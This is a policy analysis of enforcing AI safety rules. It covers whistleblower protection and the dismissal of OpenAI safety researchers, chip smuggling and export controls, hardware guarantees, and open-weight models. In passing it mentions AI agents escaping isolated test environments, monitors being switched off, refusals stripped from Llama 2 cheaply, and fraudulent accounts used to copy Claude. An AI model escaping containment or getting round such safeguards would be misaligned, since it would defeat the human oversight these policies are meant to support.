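Employees who might report a bypassed safeguard raise p, the chance of punishment in the deterrence condition. Suppose 20 people know that their company skipped a safety test, and each has a 3 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 46 per cent. If the regulator wins half of the cases it hears about, the chance of punishment is 23 per cent, which is too low to deter the developer that faced a $1.5 billion fine in the earlier example. If each person's chance of reporting is 6 per cent, the chance of punishment rises to just over 35 per cent, which is barely enough. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so a company that punishes one employee for reporting may discourage many others from doing so.

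An employee who reports can lose their job and any *unvested* shares, which they earn only by staying at the company. The company may also sue for breach of confidentiality. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, so a researcher with a reputation for talking may struggle to find similar work. For someone with $2 million in unvested shares and a 40 per cent chance of being dismissed for reporting, the expected loss is $800,000, while nearly all of the benefit goes to strangers.

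Retaliation against employees who report wrongdoing is well documented in other industries. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82 per cent said they were then fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

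### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity that had already vested. Vested equity normally belongs to the employee who earned it. The agreement also barred staff from mentioning that it existed, so people who had signed could not warn colleagues who were about to.

OpenAI could also put pressure on departing employees through its control over share sales. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees could usually sell them only when the company arranged a sale to investors, and the exit papers warned that people who refused to sign could be left out of future sales. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused anyway and put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali,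 Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision allowing it, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. He may well have signed them without reading every clause. But OpenAI could benefit from the power without using it, since the threat was enough to make people sign a promise not to criticise the company. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from that promise.

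So OpenAI changed its policy because a journalist had obtained the documents, without an order from a court or regulator. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reported that whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in July 2024 to investigate the company's earlier non-disclosure agreements. They alleged that the agreements had made staff give up their right to SEC rewards and seek the company's consent before telling regulators anything confidential. The consent requirement would have been worse than the ban on criticism, because it covered private reports to the officials responsible for investigating them.

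### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

1. Not to use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested equity because of it.
2. To create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
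3. To let staff raise such concerns publicly as well, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request is the most controversial, because a company would have to tolerate losing secrets whenever an employee decides the other channels have failed. The signatories wanted it because most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks they feared broke no law. Most of those laws also don't protect an employee who objects when a developer legally loosens its safety framework to fit a launch.

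### Three legal models

California's SB 53 now protects some AI employees, and European law protects more of them on different terms. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical provisions as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but the provisions are not yet law.

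| | California (SB 53) | Federal bill | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Almost anyone with a work connection, including contractors, job applicants and former staff |
| Which concerns count | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A substantial and specific danger, a breach of federal law on AI, or a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI | A breach of EU law in listed fields, which include the AI Act |
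| Safe channels | The attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers | Internal channels and public authorities, and the public under strict conditions |
| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees, with a heavy burden of proof on the employer | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Interim relief and full compensation, with the burden of proof on the employer |

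SB 53's protection is narrow. A billing engineer who finds that someone has switched off a filter for a large customer is probably not covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report lawbreaking, but it would not help the engineer if switching off the filter was legal.

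The danger must also reach SB 53's catastrophic threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Sayidali and her co-authors prefer the test in Grassley's bill. Congress has applied that test to government employees for decades, and courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. In their example, an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and told the government might have had no protection, because the law did not clearly forbid what OpenAI was doing.

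Their preference seems right, because an employee often cannot know how large an accident would be. Under SB 53, a tester who reports that agents can get out of their isolated environment has to judge whether escaped agents could do $1 billion of damage, and the company's lawyer can dispute that judgement in court. Under Grassley's bill, people could still argue about what makes a danger substantial, but employees would not have to forecast the damage to be protected.

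One useful provision of SB 53 requires a large developer to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who used it, and regularly inform its directors and officers about the reports. If the warnings about OpenAI's monitoring had gone through such a channel, the directors should have learned of them even if the executives wanted to keep to the schedule.

European protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began in August 2026. The EU's Whistleblower Directive lets people go to the public if they have reported a breach to the authorities and nobody has acted in time, or if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent. It covers only breaches of EU law, but an employee can report a weak safeguard that complies with the company's own framework if it breaches the AI Act. These protections may not help the people who know most, since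 a researcher employed in San Francisco could find it hard to enforce European employment rights against an American company.

Grassley's bill does not protect people who go to the press. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, wants it to protect public disclosure as a last resort. AIWI also wants a ban on agreements that discourage reporting, and court orders that could protect an employee before the case is over. The court orders may matter most to the employee, because double back pay after three years of litigation is little help to someone who has lost their income and whose former colleagues have already released the model.

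### Why did OpenAI fire three safety researchers?

On 1 October 2026, two days after signing the White House Accord, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI, and Korbak had praised OpenAI for letting him say publicly that he was unhappy with much of what it did.

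OpenAI has never published details of the alleged misconduct. It told NPR that each of the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once and the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it agreed with the recommendations in the three employees' open letter and still intended to bring in outside evaluators.

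The researchers say they were given different reasons for being fired. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak was told verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator studying the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and says that talking to it was his job. Balesni recalls hearing that OpenAI had lost trust because of too much contact with outside safety organisations. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email.

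In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answer these points. They write that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being developed during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. He discussed it with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

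Later reports said that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that they used Signal, which OpenAI had not approved, but that OpenAI said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected a leak of model designs. The three deny being the source of a September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and point out that the article damaged their own work.

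Disappearing messages prove little by themselves. Many people who work in security use them by habit, because a message that no longer exists cannot be stolen. But they also prevent an employer from checking what an employee with access to valuable secrets has told an outsider, and prevent the employee from proving that the messages were harmless. OpenAI had grounds to worry about leaks. In the same month, police arrested one of its engineers, who was accused of bugging an executive meeting room and denies the accusation.

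The harshest criticism came from advocates who help AI whistleblowers. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a Fortune commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. Koch also co-wrote the article in favour of Grassley's bill. The timing does look bad for OpenAI, but their argument holds only if the researchers shared the kind of information OpenAI had promised to share, and nobody outside the dispute can tell whether they did.

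OpenAI may have had good reasons for all three dismissals, and privacy and the risk of a lawsuit may explain why it has not disclosed them. The effect on the remaining staff depends more on whether they can tell what the three did wrong than on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them. If they cannot tell, their safest course is to avoid outside evaluators altogether. The House Democrats asked Altman to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared and why it justified dismissal, and to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information.

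### Would the law have protected them?

Whistleblower law probably did not protect the researchers' conversations with METR and Greenblatt. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and suitable people inside the company, but not reports to outside research groups. Grassley's bill would not have changed this. Even the European directive fits these conversations poorly, because a private chat with a researcher is neither a report to an authority nor a disclosure to the public.

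The three also deny leaking anything. They say they were doing their jobs, not that they exposed a danger and deserve protection for it. American employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason that is not illegal, so it might be lawful to fire someone for a misunderstanding about which messaging app to use.

Their better argument under SB 53 would rest on what they told OpenAI's managers. Korbak and Balesni, at least, probably count as covered employees. If one of them had warned a manager about a catastrophic danger, and could show that the warning contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Both sides would then have to produce the evidence the public has not seen. But the researchers' letter describes general worries about models becoming harder to monitor, and a court might decide that these were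 part of an ordinary policy debate rather than a warning of a specific danger.

An earlier case shows why the burden of proof matters. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and her co-authors observe that hardly anyone in her position can prove retaliation. A company that wants to punish a critic can usually find a rule the critic has broken, but a company with no such motive may also have to dismiss a critic for breaking a rule. A law that makes employers produce their evidence can help distinguish these cases, though it will make some employers slower to dismiss people who deserve it.

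### Should regulators pay for reports?

Protection from retaliation at best restores what employees had before they reported. Since 2010, American law has also rewarded whistleblowers in finance. The SEC pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including almost $279 million to one person.

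The best evidence that rewards encourage reporting comes from the False Claims Act, an older scheme that lets a person who exposes fraud against the US government sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. The government pays many medical bills, so these rewards are often available in health care. Dyck and his co-authors found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care but only 14 per cent in other industries. Across all industries, employees exposed 17 per cent of cases, more than auditors (10 per cent) or the SEC (7 per cent). Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap between them.

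The same percentages would achieve little under SB 53. If California paid a whistleblower 30 per cent of its maximum fine, the reward would be $300,000, much less than the $800,000 that the researcher in the earlier example expected to lose. A low cap on fines therefore weakens the incentive to report as well as the deterrent to developers. Ten per cent of a $1.5 billion European fine would be $150 million, but the EU does not offer rewards.

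An employee of an AI developer can already claim an SEC reward for reporting that the developer misled its investors, for instance by secretly turning off a safeguard it had told them about. Like a shareholder lawsuit, the reward program does not help if the developer removes the safeguard openly.

Rewarding whistleblowers with a share of the fine also suits fraud better than accidents. People usually expose fraud after the money has gone, when there is something to recover. The most valuable report about an AI model would come before anyone was hurt, and perhaps before the company had broken a rule, so there might be no fine to share. A fixed payment for any report the regulator confirms would reward early warnings too, though officials would have to decide how much preventing an accident was worth.

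### Trade secrets, leaks and false reports

Developers have legitimate secrets, some of which would be dangerous to reveal. An employee who published a model's design to prove that it was unsafe could help a rival or a foreign government build another one. That risk is a strong reason for employees to be careful about whom they tell, but a weak reason for them to stay silent. American law already protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. Congress could extend that protection to reports of serious dangers that are still legal. Officials who receive such reports would need secure systems and enough technical knowledge to understand them. An employee usually would not have to hand over weights or code to explain that a monitor was off.

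Public disclosure needs tighter limits. An employee could tell the public that a company had ignored a warning about its filters without describing how to get past them. The European condition that the authorities must normally get a chance to act first also allows time to fix the weakness before attackers hear about it.

Some reports will be wrong, and a few will be malicious. Grassley's bill requires a reasonable belief, so an employee who made an honest mistake would still be protected, while European countries must punish people who knowingly publish false information. Rewards based on penalties also discourage people from making up claims, because a false report earns nothing. Dyck and his colleagues found no sign that stronger financial incentives led to more frivolous lawsuits. A regulator still has to read the reports it receives. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about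 25,000 tips, and more than half came from two people.

Rewards might also tempt an employee to let a problem grow before reporting it, or to go to the government without telling a manager who could have fixed it the same day. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay. It also lets people report internally first, and if they come to the SEC within 120 days, it treats them as having done so on the date of their internal report. An AI regulator could copy both rules, although 120 days would be too long if the model was due for release the next week.

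None of these rules covers what a researcher may say to METR in routine work. Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company could list the approved organisations, the kinds of information staff may share with each, and the apps they may use. It could also have someone other than an employee's manager settle doubtful cases. If OpenAI had issued such rules before the Hugging Face investigation, it could have shown its staff which rule the researchers had broken.

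## How can outsiders who profit from defeating controls be stopped?

OpenAI can fire employees who break its rules, but it cannot fire a chip dealer or a stranger who downloads a model. Most laws on AI developers do not apply to these outsiders either. Governments have faced this problem before, because when a control is expensive or annoying, somebody will make money by selling a way around it.

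### Why chip smuggling pays

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time it has normally refused one. Chinese buyers still want the chips, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that smuggled ones can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Someone who buys $100 million of servers and resells them at 1.5 times the price makes $50 million before paying brokers and shippers. Reselling the chips is legal within China, so most of the risk falls on the people who get them out of the legitimate supply chain.

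American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, which is $200 million in this example. By the deterrence condition, the fine outweighs the gain only if the chance of paying it is above 25 per cent, or above 50 per cent if the chips sell for double. Epoch's median guess is that 25 per cent of the diverted computing power has been discovered, with a very wide range of 10 to 80 per cent. The guess is based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

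So the maximum fine might only just cancel the profit at the lower price, if every detected smuggler was convicted and could pay. Many could not, because a small trading company can lack the assets to pay, as a developer can after a catastrophe. The threat of prison therefore matters more here than for most of the rules on developers.

### How many chips get through?

The best estimates of how many controlled chips reach China have risen sharply. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a think tank, guessed that hundreds, or at most a few thousand, would arrive that year. CNAS (2025) put the figure for 2024 at around 140,000, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

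Epoch estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022) into China, about a third of the country's total. It is 90 per cent confident that the figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated this number in two ways. It added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about what journalists and investigators missed.

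The first method also relies heavily on two cases, which make up about nine tenths of the alleged total. One concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The rest were not necessarily smuggled, and Epoch allows that none of them may have reached China.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often disagree, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain by differences in bookkeeping.

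### The prosecutions so far

The other large case concerns Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged co-founder Wally Liaw and two other people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors say $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone. A contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty, while Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

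On 8 December, prosecutors added another defendant and alleged that the group had diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Epoch treated the two cases as separate, so it may have counted some chips twice if the allegation is true.

In October, the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small Californian technology company. The Justice Department accuses him of smuggling by using false paperwork and shipments through third countries (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). He could receive up to 20 years in prison (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026).

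*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that eleven people have been charged in four cases since November 2025, and that two of them have pleaded guilty. The $974 million appears to include only $510 million from the Super Micro case, so the alleged schemes were about three times as large as that total. Most of the defendants have not been tried, and it is too early to say how much prison time a smuggler should expect.

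Prosecution also comes late. Epoch points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. That helps prosecutors, but by then the chips are already in China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) compares the sums involved with the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The bureau's whole budget in 2025 was about $191 million, less than a tenth of the value of the Super Micro scheme.

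A supplier could often notice a problem sooner. In the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors say the company buying the servers did not have the capacity to store or use them all. Anyone who compared the buyer's orders with its data centres might have asked where the surplus servers were going, but a seller who asks may lose a very large customer.

A supplier can also try to influence an investigation. The New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce Department investigators looking into Megaspeed and said that a senior official had given permission. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) records the report and the department's reply that it acted "strictly by the book". A company may legitimately talk to investigators through its lawyers, and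 the report does not establish that Nvidia obstructed anything. But the reported contact is a reason not to rely on chipmakers as the main source of information about their own customers.

### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips in a data centre abroad instead of smuggling them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not treated providing computing power over a network as an export.

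Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent in this way. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the lowest figure is about as large as Epoch's central estimate of the total computing power smuggled by the end of 2025.

A rule that took effect on 19 November closed much of this gap. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that will supply a significant amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users, because the Bureau does not consider them a comparable threat.

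The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly equal to 760 H100s, far fewer than a developer needs to train a frontier model. The rule adds up the performance of data centres that work as one, and it covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after receiving the chips.

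An exporter breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, but in export law this includes being aware that the use is highly probable and ignoring it, so a seller cannot protect itself simply by not asking about the use. The harder problem is that the limit applies to what a data centre supplies, not to everything a customer rents. To find out how much computing power one Chinese developer was using in total, someone would have to compare the customer lists of unrelated companies.

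The Bureau also now requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. It threatens trade restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. American companies are exempt from the new licence requirement if the exporter reports the sale, so it matters who really owns a company. In November, ANI's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) described a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

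### Licences in return for a share of sales

While prosecuting smugglers, the US government also began to earn money from legal chip sales to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling certain weaker chips there. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200, in return for 25 per cent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the second change into effect in January. The Bureau would consider each licence application for the H200 and similar chips on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Sellers must certify that there is enough supply for American customers and must have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing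 Commodities* explains. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also lists a 25 per cent tariff and a cap that limits sales of a chip in China to half of what American customers buy. The Chinese importer must also check its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), but American officials can hardly verify that from Washington.

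Charging for an export licence faces legal obstacles, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. When the companies made the 15 per cent agreement, no published regulation supported it. The agreement may have raised very little money, because China then restricted imports of the Nvidia chip it covered.

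The H200 arrangement has a better legal basis. The chips are made in Taiwan and pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, so the government can charge its 25 per cent as an import tariff under a law that allows tariffs for national security. A court might still rule that the tariff is in substance an export tax, but the companies best placed to sue are those that pay it, and they want to keep their licences.

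Supporters say sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Legal sales should also reduce the premium that smugglers earn. Epoch notes that demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the United States first lifted its 2025 ban on the weaker Nvidia chip. Legal sales have this advantage even if the government takes no share.

Critics in both parties object that the payments give the government a stake in loosening the control. If H200 sales to China reached $20 billion a year, a 25 per cent share would be $5 billion, about 26 times the Bureau's 2025 budget. An official who found a new reason to refuse licences would be asking the Treasury to give up that money. Governments always have some interest in allowing exports because they tax the profits, but this payment is much larger in proportion and comes directly from the decision to relax a particular control.

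The case for charging is also weak. Collecting $5 billion does not make the chips less useful to China's military, and if they would not seriously help it, there is little reason to restrict them. A charge makes sense for a moderate risk that the government can price, but the 25 per cent rate does not appear to be based on any published estimate of the harm, which could be considerable. The think tank IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if there were no legal exports and no smuggling. It expected that advantage to shrink dramatically if the government approved the B30A, a newer chip than the H200.

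### Chips that check or enforce rules themselves

Customs checks and licences are meant to control where a chip goes, but controls can also be built into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor, protected by a tamper-resistant enclosure, that sits alongside an AI chip and produces evidence of what the chip has done. This evidence could confirm to another government that a data centre had followed agreed safety rules while training and testing a model. Stronger versions would block forbidden uses or stop the chip from working when its operating licence ran out.

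These guarantees would address a weakness of the November rule, which depends on what data centres say about their customers. But people can tamper with the processor, swap it during manufacture, or train a model on chips without one. The last problem is already large, since cloud companies and others have bought chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s since 2022.

Aarne and Petrie therefore propose extensive human supervision, with inspectors at the factories, a register of chips and data centres, and random tests of finished devices by independent laboratories. They suggest examining about one device in 1,000 very thoroughly. If a manufacturer slipped 1,000 compromised devices past the other checks, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With 100 compromised devices, the chance would be below 10 per cent.

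Random testing is much better at protecting against secret training of a frontier model, which would require many compromised chips, than against cheating that requires fewer. Aarne and Petrie think a few compromised chips could be enough to break rules on using or retraining a model, and that one might be enough to steal it.

Chip designers also face commercial pressure to release products before their competitors, which Aarne and Petrie say typically leads to compromises in security testing. Buyers cannot easily judge how secure a chip is. Aarne and Petrie prefer an open design that experts from several countries have reviewed. Nvidia has publicly opposed built-in kill switches because hackers might exploit them. That is a serious objection to a badly designed switch, though Nvidia would also lose sales if its chips did not work for some buyers.

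Finally, detection deters cheating only if a penalty follows. Aarne and Petrie assume that governments would retaliate against a country caught cheating. For a company, the equivalent would be a law that punishes tampering even if nobody has misused the chip.

### What truck owners did to their pollution controls

The United States already has such a law for vehicles, the Clean Air Act, which forbids anyone to remove or disable their emission controls. It also forbids making, selling or installing a part whose main effect is to defeat those controls, if the person knows or should know that the part is for that use. Prosecutors therefore don't have to show that a particular truck polluted a particular town.

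Volkswagen put its defeat device into new cars, but there is also a large trade in devices that owners buy later to get more power or avoid expensive repairs. In 2020, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that over about a decade, owners had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups, around 15 per cent of those originally equipped with them. The agency expected these pickups to emit as much extra nitrogen oxide as about 9 million additional trucks with working controls would.

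A very large number of people broke the ban even though it was clear, partly because penalties were low. H&S Performance, a Utah company that had sold more than 100,000 of the devices, settled with the agency for $1 million in 2015. That was less than $10 per device, when the law allowed up to $3,750. Buyers usually paid hundreds of dollars for each device, so the penalty was a minor business cost.

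The agency made these devices a national enforcement priority from 2020 to 2023 and focused on manufacturers and sellers. It forced some businesses to stop, but it does not appear to have repeated its estimate of tampered trucks, so nobody can say how much the total fell. The government also sued eBay over more than 343,000 devices listed on its site, but a judge dismissed the case in 2024, partly because US law protects websites from liability for what their users post.

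The largest penalty went to a supplier, the engine maker Cummins, which agreed in 2024 to pay $1.675 billion over devices in hundreds of thousands of pickups, well over $1,000 per truck. Enforcement has since weakened. President Trump pardoned a Wyoming mechanic convicted of disabling emission controls, and in January 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' diagnostic systems, though civil cases remained possible. Enforcement of a ban on tampering with AI chips could weaken in the same way, especially if many respectable businesses found the chips' restrictions a nuisance.

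### When anyone can download the model

A truck owner at least has to buy a device and risk a roadside inspection. Someone who downloads an openly released model escapes the developer's filters and monitors, and has no account that a company could close. Removing the model's refusals can also be cheap. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research removed them from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

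The law can still punish someone who uses such a model to commit a crime, but usually only after the harm. Regulators can also oversee the owners of large data centres, where most businesses will run the best open models because these need many expensive chips. But regulators cannot do much about a small group with its own hardware, and chips get cheaper every year.

Export law does not help either. In January 2025 the US introduced a control on model weights, but it covered only models whose weights were not public (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed the category for weights. Extending the control to published weights would have achieved little, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

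The remaining option is for the developer to act before it publishes the model. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did with part of its model's hacking knowledge. A regulator could require the developer to test the model assuming users will remove every refusal, and to withhold the weights if the result is too dangerous. Withholding weights would have a real downside, since open models let researchers study AI and let hospitals and small companies use it without sending their data to a large developer. The downside is smallest if the rule applies only to abilities that could cause mass harm. The rule would also have to apply abroad, because users can download a Chinese model as easily as an American one.

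### Checking who the customer is

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can refuse a customer, but only if it knows who the customer is. Banks have to verify their clients' identities, and AI companies could do the same. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that similar checks for computing power are necessary to enforce existing controls. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but it did not finish the rule before the Biden administration left office.

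Simple checks do not stop a well-funded customer. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy some of Claude's abilities, although it does not offer Claude in China. If stricter checks had raised the price of each false account to $50, the accounts would have cost $1.2 million in total, which a large AI developer could easily afford. Paying $50 each time might still be too expensive for a lone criminal who needs a new account after every suspension.

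Identity checks are more useful when a company combines them with monitoring. Checks make it harder for someone to return after the company has closed their account, and monitoring patterns of use can reveal that many accounts belong to the same customer. But checks also drive away honest people who value their privacy or lack the right documents. A company could limit this by asking for proof only from customers who want access to dangerous abilities, such as a security firm that needs hacking tools. It would still lose some customers to less strict competitors unless the law set a minimum standard for all companies.

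### Users, sellers or suppliers?

A government with limited staff has to choose whom to pursue.

| Target | Examples | Cost of enforcement | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Truck owners, companies renting chips, people running downloaded models | High, because there are so many | Small, except against very large users |
| Sellers of evasion | Chip smugglers, makers of defeat devices, sellers of false accounts | Moderate, with slow investigations | Large at first, but new sellers can replace them |
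| Suppliers | Chipmakers, server makers, cloud companies, AI developers | Low for the government, but honest customers face checks and delays | Largest, if penalties exceed the profit from careless sales |

Pursuing sellers can cost far less than inspecting trucks, although owners keep the devices they have already bought. If the 550,000 altered trucks make up 15 per cent of diesel pickups, the government would have to inspect about 3.7 million pickups to find them all. At $100 each, the inspections would cost $370 million, or about $670 for each altered truck found. If an investigation of one manufacturer cost $2 million and stopped the sale of another 100,000 devices, it would cost $20 per device.

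Sellers are harder to eliminate when the premium is high, because every arrest leaves customers for someone else. Suppliers are harder to replace, because Nvidia designs most of the chips that smugglers want and only a few companies build them into servers on a large scale. They also know more about their customers than an investigator does, so it makes sense to place the main duty on suppliers and reserve criminal charges for people who deceive them.

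A duty on suppliers needs a penalty that outweighs the sales they would lose by complying. Suppose a server maker would earn $250 million from a suspicious order, with a one-in-four chance that regulators would later show it had ignored the warning signs. A penalty below $1 billion would not be enough to make it refuse. Super Micro is not a defendant in the criminal case over its servers. The three people charged in March face prison partly for allegedly hiding the servers' destination from the company.
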